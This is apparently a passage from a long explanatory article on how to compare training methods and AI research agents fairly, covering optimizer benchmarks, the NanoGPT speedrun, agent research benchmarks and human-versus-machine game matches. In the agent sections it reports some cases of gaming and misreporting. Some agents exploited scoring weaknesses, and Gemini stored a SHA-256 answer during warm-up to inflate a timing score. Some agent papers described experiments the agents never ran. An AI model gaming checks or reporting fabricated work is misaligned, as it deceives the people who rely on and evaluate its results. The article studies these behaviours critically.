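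Schedule-Free AdamW keeps its learning rate constant and uses an average of the parameters from its training steps for evaluation, so the length of training doesn't have to be set in advance. In Bolatov and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia text, it had the best score at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500. The other six optimizers then lowered their learning rates over the last 6,000 steps, and all six overtook it.

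The same effect can distort a time-to-target comparison. Suppose a researcher plans a 100,000-step run with AdamW and records when it reaches the loss that another method reached in 50,000 steps. AdamW's learning rate is still high at that point. In a run planned to end at 50,000 steps, the rate would already have fallen, and AdamW might have reached the target much sooner. A fair comparison needs a separate run for each stopping point.

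### Diffusion models

Bolatov and colleagues tested whether the results for ordinary language models carry over to diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted data. They tuned seven optimizers with the same search, using 100 trials each on two tasks and 50 on the other two, and then ran full-length training three times with the best settings. Lower scores are better in every row of the table.

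| Task | Tuned AdamW | Best alternative | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 1.815 | 1.807 (MARS-M) | no |
| Molecules | 2.072 | 2.066 (SOAP) | yes, 0.3% |
| News sentences | 68.2 | 61.6 (Muon) | yes, 10% |
| Photographs of faces | 6.88 | 6.32 (MARS-M) | no |

The only large result is on news sentences, where the runs lasted 3% as long as those in the original research on that type of model. The ranking also changed from task to task. SOAP came first on molecules and fifth on news, although both tasks use the same kind of network.

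The methods got equal tuning, but to save money, each trial lasted only a fifth of a full run. The search may therefore have favoured settings that do well early in training.

The experiment on faces also shows a problem with using loss as the target. The seven optimizers ended within 1.8% of each other on loss, but their scores for how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones ranged from 6.3 to 15.3. SOAP had the lowest loss but only the fourth-best score for its pictures.

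### Equal effort is hard to define

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) had identified the same weakness years earlier. It started from a mathematical argument about Adam, the forerunner of AdamW. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam behaves like momentum, a simpler method that follows a running average of the gradients. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum. Two published studies had found that Adam did worse, but they had tuned little more than the learning rate.

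Choi and colleagues reproduced those results and then widened the hyperparameter search. In one experiment, the difference between four optimizers disappeared. In another, on small images, Adam had performed worse than momentum but now performed better. The best values of ε across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude, although most researchers left ε at its default.

Nado and colleagues (2021) found that standard optimizers, once tuned, matched LARS and LAMB, two optimizers designed for training with very large batches.

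Allowing every method the same number of trials, as Bolatov and colleagues did, still leaves the comparison uneven. A method with more settings has them searched less thoroughly, and AdamW starts with an advantage because people have spent years learning which values work. Choi and colleagues admit that prior experience also shaped which values they searched, and that the effort behind it is hard to measure.

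### AlgoPerf: tuning as part of the method

AlgoPerf, the contest in which methods race to a set accuracy, deals with this by making entrants responsible for tuning. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) proposed the contest because the lack of a convincing way to compare methods had stalled progress. All entrants train the same networks on the same hardware. Under one set of rules, they must submit a range of settings to search, the same for every task. Under the other, called self-tuning, the method must leave no settings for the user to choose. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes how the organisers also run the methods on randomly drawn variants of the tasks, which makes it harder to fit a method to the published tasks.

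The first contest drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based method, won under the rules that allowed tuning. It does more work per step, but evidently made enough progress with each step to win on wall-clock time. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules with a score of 0.85. The organisers' baseline scored 0.82, and the next submission scored 0.33.

Schedule-Free AdamW later finished last on all four of Bolatov and colleagues' diffusion tasks, but both the tasks and the rules differed from AlgoPerf's. The method's main advantage is that it needs no learning-rate schedule. That matters less when every competing method gets at least 50 trials and the length of training is known in advance. A team that can do only one run may reasonably prefer the AlgoPerf result, while a team that can do 50 may prefer Bolatov and colleagues' result.

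An AlgoPerf score measures how often a method comes close to the fastest submission. For each factor τ from 1 upwards, the organisers calculate the share of tasks on which the method reached the target within τ times the fastest submission's time. The score is the average of that share over the range of τ. Suppose τ runs from 1 to 4. A method that is fastest on half the tasks and fails on the rest scores 0.5. One that always takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest submission scores (4 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83. A new, faster entrant can lower other methods' scores even though the target is fixed. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, which reports the latest results, therefore also checks how the ranking changes if the organisers count steps instead of time, or relax the targets.

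MLCommons, the consortium behind AlgoPerf, also runs MLPerf Training, which uses a fixed target for a different purpose. Companies train a specified network to a specified quality on hardware they choose, so differences in their times mostly reflect the machines and the software that runs them.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most popular race, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), has a single task, which is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. A loss of 3.28 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. Entrants must run their program enough times to show that its average loss meets the target at a significance level of 1%.

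The contest largely prevents weak baselines, because each record program becomes the one to beat and anyone may improve on it. The training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes in January 2025 and 39.9 seconds by October 2026. Brunborg (2026) then cut it to 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

Brunborg's program uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most where the test text repeats something in the table. On a few passages, including extracts from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, they cut the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the overall gain, however, came from more ordinary phrases.

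This is a legitimate way to predict text, and any valid probability model may be used to reach the target. But the original program produced a network that predicts text unaided, while Brunborg's produces one that relies on a very large table, so the 400-fold speedup since 2024 compares the time needed to make two different kinds of model.

Record times can also change slightly without any new idea about training. Installing a newer version of PyTorch cut one record from 178 to 173.8 seconds, and a change to the timing rules raised another from 176 to 179.8 seconds. The new rules included a ban on a compiler option that saved about three seconds of timed training but took 25 minutes of preparation before the clock started.

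### Records set by AI agents

In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents built on models such as R1 and o3-mini could reproduce each record in this race, starting from the one before. The agents struggled to match the human speedups, even when given a detailed description of the code changes.

AI systems have since set new records. *Aster* (2026) credits the systems Hiverge, Locus and Aster with gains of 1.3%, 0.9% and 1.6%. Aster improved GPU kernels, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. But other entrants were improving the program too, and in the record history that Brunborg reproduces, the entry for kernel optimisations starts from 92.1 seconds and saves 0.42 seconds, or 0.5%. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive made a larger gain, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

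Agents have made more progress on a separate track that counts steps, so an optimizer that takes longer per step carries no penalty. Entrants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial parameters and some other settings. The company Prime Intellect let two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work on this track for two weeks. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Opus reaching 2,930. They used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours.

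In May 2026, a result of 2,930 steps beat the human baseline. People then lowered the record by almost 400 steps, perhaps building on the agents' work, so the same result would have been much less impressive later that year. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* scores 18 models by how much of the gap between a starting point and the human record they closed. Its percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps and closed only 52% of the gap. Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 82% with 2,726 steps.

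### Beyond one target, one scale and one machine

A speedrun method might be useful only for reaching 3.28 on a small model with eight H100s. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, but he tested the October 2024 program on a network with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual size. The program matched an earlier one's result on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. The speedup on the small model was by then between three- and fourfold, so most of the gain carried over to the larger model and the different target.

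Other evidence also suggests that the gains extend beyond the contest. Andrej Karpathy, whose GPT-2 replication set the original target, says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, a program for training small chat models, came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison 2026). For about $73, nanochat can now train a model that beats the original GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for each speedrun record fell roughly in line with the training time. If so, most of the gains came from reducing the computation needed, which should help on other machines too, and not from making better use of the H100.

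Muon is the hardest case to judge. It entered the speedrun in October 2024, when it helped cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models, among those trained with it. Yet Wen and colleagues' curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far smaller than Kimi K2. That prediction is extrapolated from 16 runs on much smaller models, so the developers' choice of Muon is a good reason to doubt it. But they may also have valued Muon's lower memory use, and only a tuned AdamW run at the same size would show how much training time Muon saved.

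## AI research agents on a fixed time budget

Most tests of AI research agents fix the time and score how far the agent gets, whereas entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun race to a fixed target. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next without a person directing each step. Fixing the time suits open-ended research because nobody has to know the best possible answer in advance. But the result depends on how many hours the evaluator allows, and agents and people use that time very differently.

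### How the starting point moves the score

The AutoLab benchmark gives an agent a poor program to improve, instructions, and a script for testing its changes. An expert has written a much better version, which the agent never sees. The agent works until it decides to stop or time runs out, and then an automatic scorer tests the agent's final version on hidden data.

Xu and colleagues set time limits ranging from 2 hours for the smallest puzzles to 12 hours for work on language models. They wanted to allow several rounds of experiments while keeping the test affordable, and they shrank some training tasks to fit. The limits are therefore not estimates of how long an expert would need, unlike the human times that METR uses to measure difficulty.

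AutoLab's simple score is the ordinary normalised score, the share of the gap between the starting program and the expert's that the agent closes.

Suppose the expert's program takes 20 seconds and the agent's takes 40. If the starting program took 100 seconds, the agent scores 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. If it took 60 seconds, the agent scores 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. AutoLab scores running times with its logarithmic formula, which puts the expert at 0.5, but the agent's score still depends on the starting program's time.

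| Starting program | Agent's program | Expert's program | Simple score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The agent wrote the same program in both rows, but the worse starting point gave it a higher score. On the logarithmic scale, an agent that beats the expert gets a lower score from a worse starting point. For example, a program that takes 10 seconds scores 0.72 from a start of 100 seconds and 0.82 from a start of 60 seconds. A very slow starting program moves every score closer to the expert's.

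The choice of starting program affects how much each task counts in the average, so it can change the overall order of two agents, though not their order on a single task. On the simple scale, agents at 30 and 40 seconds are 0.125 apart when the starting program takes 100 seconds and 0.25 apart when it takes 60.

The logarithmic scale can still separate agents that beat the expert. On one AutoLab task, the starting program took about 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got down to 18 milliseconds after about 40 minutes, while three other models reached between 50 and 80. The simple formula is capped at 1, so it would give all four models the maximum score. The logarithmic one gives Opus 0.93 and the others between 0.56 and 0.67.

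### Seven models on 36 tasks

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on all 36 AutoLab tasks in June and July 2026, with the original time limits. Every model worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, and attempted each task three times.

| Model | Average score | Average of the best of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
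| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 |

The gap between the top and bottom models is 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 on best attempts. The weaker models can often find a good solution, but not reliably.

All seven models had the same time budgets, the shortest of which was two hours, but Gemini stopped after 66 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 after 70. Their scores therefore don't show what they could do with the full time. Gemini measured only two or three versions per run, and the first scored 84% of its eventual best, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5, which measured about ten.

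Xu and colleagues had seen some earlier models stop too soon and others run out of time. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for so long on the GPU tasks that in 9 of 12 runs it took fewer than ten actions before the deadline. Instructions can change this behaviour. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one simple agent program and 0.64 with another that told it to keep improving its work, while the cost per run rose from $0.40 to $2.05. Li and colleagues found much smaller effects when they swapped Claude Code for other agent programs. The average scores of the three models they tested moved by at most 0.055, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

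The ranking looks different at equal cost. An average run cost an estimated $89.90 with Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5, ignoring the discounts that providers give for repeated input. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost about $50, and the best of the three averaged 0.772, compared with 0.739 for a single $90 run of Opus. Running GPT-5.5 three times only helps a user who can tell which run is best, which is easy when the goal is a faster program but hard when it is a good research paper.

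High scores didn't usually come from new ideas. Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in total, and judged that three took a novel approach and 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini had to speed up a standard calculation called SHA-256. Its program stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run, which raised its best score on the task by 0.62 without making the calculation faster.

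### Other budgets

The choice of time limit can reverse a ranking. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave agents an hour for each scientific programming task and recorded when they solved it. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% solved to Astra's 63.1%, at more than twice the cost per task.

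In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) limited both time and money. They took five papers from leading 2025 conferences and removed each paper's own method, but kept the data, the tests and the older methods it had improved on. An agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a better method. The score is the agent's result divided by the published method's result, so 1 means the agent matched the human researchers.

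Because this score ignores the starting point, it can make an agent look far better than it is. On one task, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4% and the published method's was 88.0%, a ratio of 0.91. But the best of the older methods, which the agent had been given, reached 86.75%. On AutoLab's simple scale, the agent would score 0 because it did worse than the method it started from.

The agent beat the older methods in one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the published method, with a score of 1.07, but this score averages two measures, and the agent was 27% better on one and 13% worse on the other.

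Neither the time limit nor the spending limit seems to have been the main obstacle. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve. In another set of runs, they told the agent the main idea of the published method, but it still didn't beat the older methods on any of the five tasks. This suggests it had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them.

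A $10 limit would restrict expensive models more than cheap ones. The average AutoLab run cost nine times that limit with Opus 4.7, but only about $4 with LongCat-2.0 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A money limit favours cheap models, while a time limit favours models that respond quickly or do many things at once.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set no time limit. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers and listed the conditions a good study would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. Whenever an agent stopped, the evaluators restarted it and asked it to check its work, for up to five rounds.

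None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty check, for example because they described experiments the agent had never run. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and met 84% of the other conditions. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over the other agents.

A paper failed if it missed even one condition, which is a very strict standard. Some 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, a less serious fault than bad science, but 83 also missed the scientific goals. No human had carried out these studies, so it is unclear how many human papers would have passed.

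Without a time limit, nobody can blame failures on a short deadline, but the evaluator can't control how much effort each agent spends. In an analysis of 105 of the papers, the median time ranged from 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Sol's papers were much better. When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, those from longer runs were neither better nor worse. This is weak evidence about the value of time, because the agents chose when to stop and may have worked longest on the problems that were hardest for them.

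### The same question as human researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same questions as two human teams, but a different amount of time to work on them. Each team had written a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had not yet made it public. One team studied whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas" by changing its parameters. The other studied how to detect when a model for data tables has become unreliable because the data have changed.

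The human authors spent months on their papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had five days, plus a sixth when their first drafts fell short. Each agent also had $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU allowance. Each received one question, narrower than the whole paper, and the authors had helped set these budgets at a level they thought sufficient to answer it.

The authors then graded the agents' papers on a conference review form, where 1 is a strong reject and 6 a strong accept. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers objected to small or artificial data sets, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and very unclear writing. They were impressed that the agents had surveyed the literature and run hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments without help.

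The authors were well qualified to judge these papers because they had worked on the same questions. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also didn't score the human papers on the same form, so the experiment gives no human score to compare with the agents' scores. It shows only that the agents failed to reach a conference standard as two sets of authors understood it.

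Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. In a repeat of the second study, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused, but its work had many of the same weaknesses. The agents stopped using the time they had, which is strong evidence that they weren't short of it. However, the paper covers only two research questions, and it discloses that the leaders of the team that chose them include known sceptics of runaway AI progress.

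### PaperBench and the order at different hours

An older experiment, *PaperBench* (2025), shows most clearly how a time limit can decide whether people or AI score higher. It asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model graded the attempts against detailed lists of requirements that the evaluators wrote with the papers' authors. With a 12-hour limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models often quit early, so the evaluators removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps. o1 then scored higher, at 24.4% to Claude's 16.1%.

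For the human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning worked on four of the papers. They worked part-time over up to four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when an experiment ran unattended. The evaluators also let o1 run for 36 hours. It was ahead at first, because it wrote a lot of code quickly while the people were probably still reading, but its score barely rose after the first hour. The people were ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

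After a few hours, o1 would have appeared better than PhD-level researchers, but after two days it would have appeared worse.

Other conditions favoured the people. Three people tried each paper, and only the one with the best result after a week continued, whereas o1's score was the average of three runs. The people could also choose papers that suited them and use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. These advantages may explain part of the final gap, but they can't explain why o1 stopped improving.

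We can't judge current agents by the 24-hour crossover. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that newer systems scored between 45% and 61% on one of the 20 papers.

### Equal hours, money or computation

An hour of working time means different things for an agent and a person. An agent can work through the night, so the six days in the NeurIPS case studies contained 144 possible working hours, about as many as a person has in three and a half 40-hour weeks. Many copies of an agent can also run at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The figure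 of 88 hours greatly understates the work involved, which would cost a customer several million dollars or more by an outside estimate.

Clock time also includes delays unrelated to ability. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out that it depends on both the speed of the model's servers and the time the scorer takes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), roughly 90% of one project's ten or so weeks went on training networks or waiting for a free computer. A person would have had to wait too, so even an agent that thought instantly could have shortened the project by only about a tenth.

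Giving agents and people equal money is the better comparison for someone deciding which to pay for. At an assumed $100 an hour, $3,000 buys 30 hours of a researcher's time, while three months of full-time work costs about $50,000. The agents in the case studies therefore had a much smaller budget than the human teams, and they spent less than half of it. The cost of an agent should also include human supervision, which in the ten-week project took one to two hours a day while the agent was active. The results of this comparison will change as prices change.

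Giving people and agents equal computation works well for experiments, because both need the same GPUs to run them. *TasteVal* gives each side 40 GPU-hours and a looser limit of 120 hours of elapsed time, so the main difficulty is choosing which experiments are worth running. This seems the fairest way to compare research judgement. The GPU budget doesn't include the computation that the model uses to think, for which people have no equivalent.

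Evaluators who compare agents only with each other can count that thinking as well. *Stateless Language Agents* counts all the tokens an agent reads and writes. *FML-bench* (2026) gives six agent designs 100 steps each and runs them all on GPT-5.4, so that differences in their results come from the design, not the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that without a matched and published budget, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from a better method or higher spending.

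Whichever quantity evaluators hold equal, they can record the score at several points during the attempt, as PaperBench did at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. Readers can then look up the score for their own deadline. That score is only an approximation, because an agent or a person given one hour would plan the work differently from one given 36.

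## Chess, Go and StarCraft: what counts as equal terms

Chess players also play to a time budget, set by a clock for each side, but a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody needs a formula to score it. Machines caught up with people at such games long ago. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM, lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by one point. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

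Programs now play chess and Go better than people do, but after most of the famous matches, players and commentators argued about whether the terms had been equal. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews these disputes and lists seven ways in which the two sides can differ: perception, action, practice, knowledge collected by others, computing power, psychology and common sense.

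### Unequal terms in famous matches

The program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. A main complaint was that it received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight at once, as numbers, while a person has to click on the units one by one.

The program's speed was an issue in its 2018 matches. OpenAI had given it a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly a person's, but it still interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. OpenAI had also changed the rules so that players could use only some of the game's characters, nobody could fight a powerful monster called Roshan, and enemies couldn't kill the couriers that carry items. These changes applied to both sides, but the human players had practised under the normal rules.

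The StarCraft program AlphaStar had far more practice than the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, when they played in 2018. DeepMind's announcement of the result, *AlphaStar* (2019), puts the program's experience at up to 200 years of play.

Deep Blue could look up openings and endgames, and IBM's team had prepared openings for Kasparov, although none of them came up. Kasparov complained that he should have had access to the computer's previous games. AlphaGo used its computing power to play out possible continuations before choosing a move. Lee Sedol would have needed spare boards to do the same, which competitive players are not allowed to use.

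Ke Jie, another leading Go player who lost to AlphaGo, said that psychological factors may be people's weakest point. But people usually have the advantage in common sense. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game can guess that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire.

When people compete with each other, organisers mostly regulate how players perceive and act, for example by banning programmable mice, and treat other differences as skill. Canaan and colleagues point out that people praise a player who calculates further ahead than an opponent, but may call it unfair when a machine does the same.

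### AlphaZero against Stockfish

People can dispute the terms of a match even when both players are programs, and fatigue and eyesight don't matter. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising and how the game would end. Its chess opponent, Stockfish, had won the main computer championship in 2016 and scored positions with formulas that people had designed and tuned. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

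Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a first match of 100 games.

In a statement quoted in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to almost every condition of its match against AlphaZero. Each side had exactly one minute per move, which wasted the work put into deciding when Stockfish should spend more time on a move. The version of Stockfish was a year old, it ran more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. AlphaZero also ran on four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which nobody else could buy. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained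 that Google had used a supercomputer against something like a laptop.

A year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match that met most of these objections.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time for each side | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
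| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with a draw as half a win | 64% | 57% |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. Chess players convert scores into differences on the Elo rating scale:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(score ÷ (1 − score)).

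By this formula, AlphaZero's lead almost halved, from about 100 points to about 52, though the chess writer Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, called the two results roughly the same. Stockfish's better conditions probably explain much of the fall, but DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero, so we can't tell from the two matches how much each change contributed.

In further matches, AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black. Some of those losses may have come from randomness that DeepMind added to AlphaZero's opening moves to stop the games from repeating.

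The hardware was harder to equalise. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and DeepMind designed AlphaZero for them, so running both programs on the same machine would have handicapped one of them. David Silver and colleagues say that one of the TPUs is about as fast for this purpose as a Titan V, a professional graphics card. According to Albert Silver, a card costing $1,200 in 2018 performed almost identically to the Titan V. AlphaZero used four TPUs, so a comparable machine would be an expensive computer rather than a supercomputer.

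Games with unequal time answer the hardware objection better. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. Cutting a program's time to a tenth has much the same effect as making its chips ten times slower, so a hardware advantage could explain AlphaZero's victory only if it exceeded a factor of ten.

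None of this addresses Romstad's complaint about training. DeepMind announced that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of learning, but the training used 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate them.

The second match confirmed that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of early 2018, though by a smaller margin than the first match suggested. The broader claim about its method also held up. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the leading shogi program and 61% of its Go games against an earlier DeepMind program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still credits it as the first program to be both general and strong.

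Neither match showed that programs like Stockfish were obsolete. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a later championship final in which Stockfish beat AllieStein, a program based on a neural network, by 14 wins to 5 with 81 draws. Because AllieStein and AlphaZero are different programs, that result doesn't show whether Stockfish or AlphaZero would win today.

### AlphaStar's speed and view

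Equal terms are harder to set in StarCraft II because both players act at the same time and without pause. They gather resources, build armies and fight, seeing enemies only near their own units. A player who controls units quickly and precisely can win a battle even with the weaker army.

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO (Dario Wünsch) and then MaNa, by five games to nil each. TLO did not play the race (one of the game's three kinds of army) he specialised in. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. But AlphaStar received information about every visible unit on the map at once, while the professionals had to move a camera from place to place. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or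 its view of the map.

Critics replied that the averages didn't show what happened in battle. Korzekwa (2019) examined the recorded games in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its peak rate over five seconds was also lower, at 495 actions per minute to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions there were precise commands.

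Korzekwa also examined 15 games between professionals. The players mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450 after allowing for repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds six times. These figures are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat and was not an expert player. Another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, put AlphaStar's five-second peaks at over 1,000, according to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*.

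Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had learned pointless clicking from the human games it trained on. In that case, as Boing Boing explains, DeepMind might have had to set a speed limit high enough to allow for the wasted clicks, and this limit also allowed superhuman bursts. DeepMind later added a note to its announcement saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's, which seriously weakens its claim that speed had not decided the games.

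It was less clear how much the view mattered. DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera, and in its internal ratings this version was almost as strong as those that didn't. MaNa then beat it in a live game, but it had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him, and he had found a tactic it couldn't handle. One game isn't enough to tell whether it lost because of the camera, the shorter training or the tactic.

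In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested a later version under stricter limits, as reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It had to use the game's camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, a rate of 264 a minute, although the game's own counter may count them differently. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it observed and waited another 370 on average between observations. It also had to play all three races on four maps, whereas the first version had played one race on one map.

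AlphaStar played anonymously online against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, while TLO's, calculated from 200 recent games, was 6,334. Vinyals and colleagues estimate the chance of winning from the rating difference:

chance of winning ≈ Φ(rating difference ÷ 568),

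where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, AlphaStar would win 46% of games against TLO with its best race and 19% with its worst. The earlier version had beaten him 5–0. The stricter limits are not the only possible reason, because the later version had more races and maps to learn and TLO had played the first match with an unfamiliar race.

Separate experiments measured the effects of some of the limits. The camera limit lowered an early version's win rate against the game's built-in opponent from 96% to 87%. Severely tightening the speed limit made AlphaStar weaker, but so did loosening it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster versions spent their training perfecting battles instead of learning varied strategies. TLO similarly recalls, in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that before the limits one perfectly executed attack would often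 end the game, and that afterwards AlphaStar played a wider range of strategies.

TLO also called the new conditions very fair, though he was by then a co-author of the paper. The online games didn't test how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses, which could matter a great deal. When the public could play OpenAI Five, it won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row.

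### Fair for which question?

Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair. Organisers could try to give the person everything the machine has, starting with its opening tables, then spare boards for trying out moves, and finally the program itself. But both sides would then play the program's moves, so the match would no longer compare the person with the machine. The organisers could instead take tools away from the machine, but everything it does is stored knowledge or calculation, so there is no natural place to stop. Only a machine with a human body and a human's life experience would compete on fully equal terms. Canaan and colleagues conclude that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence.

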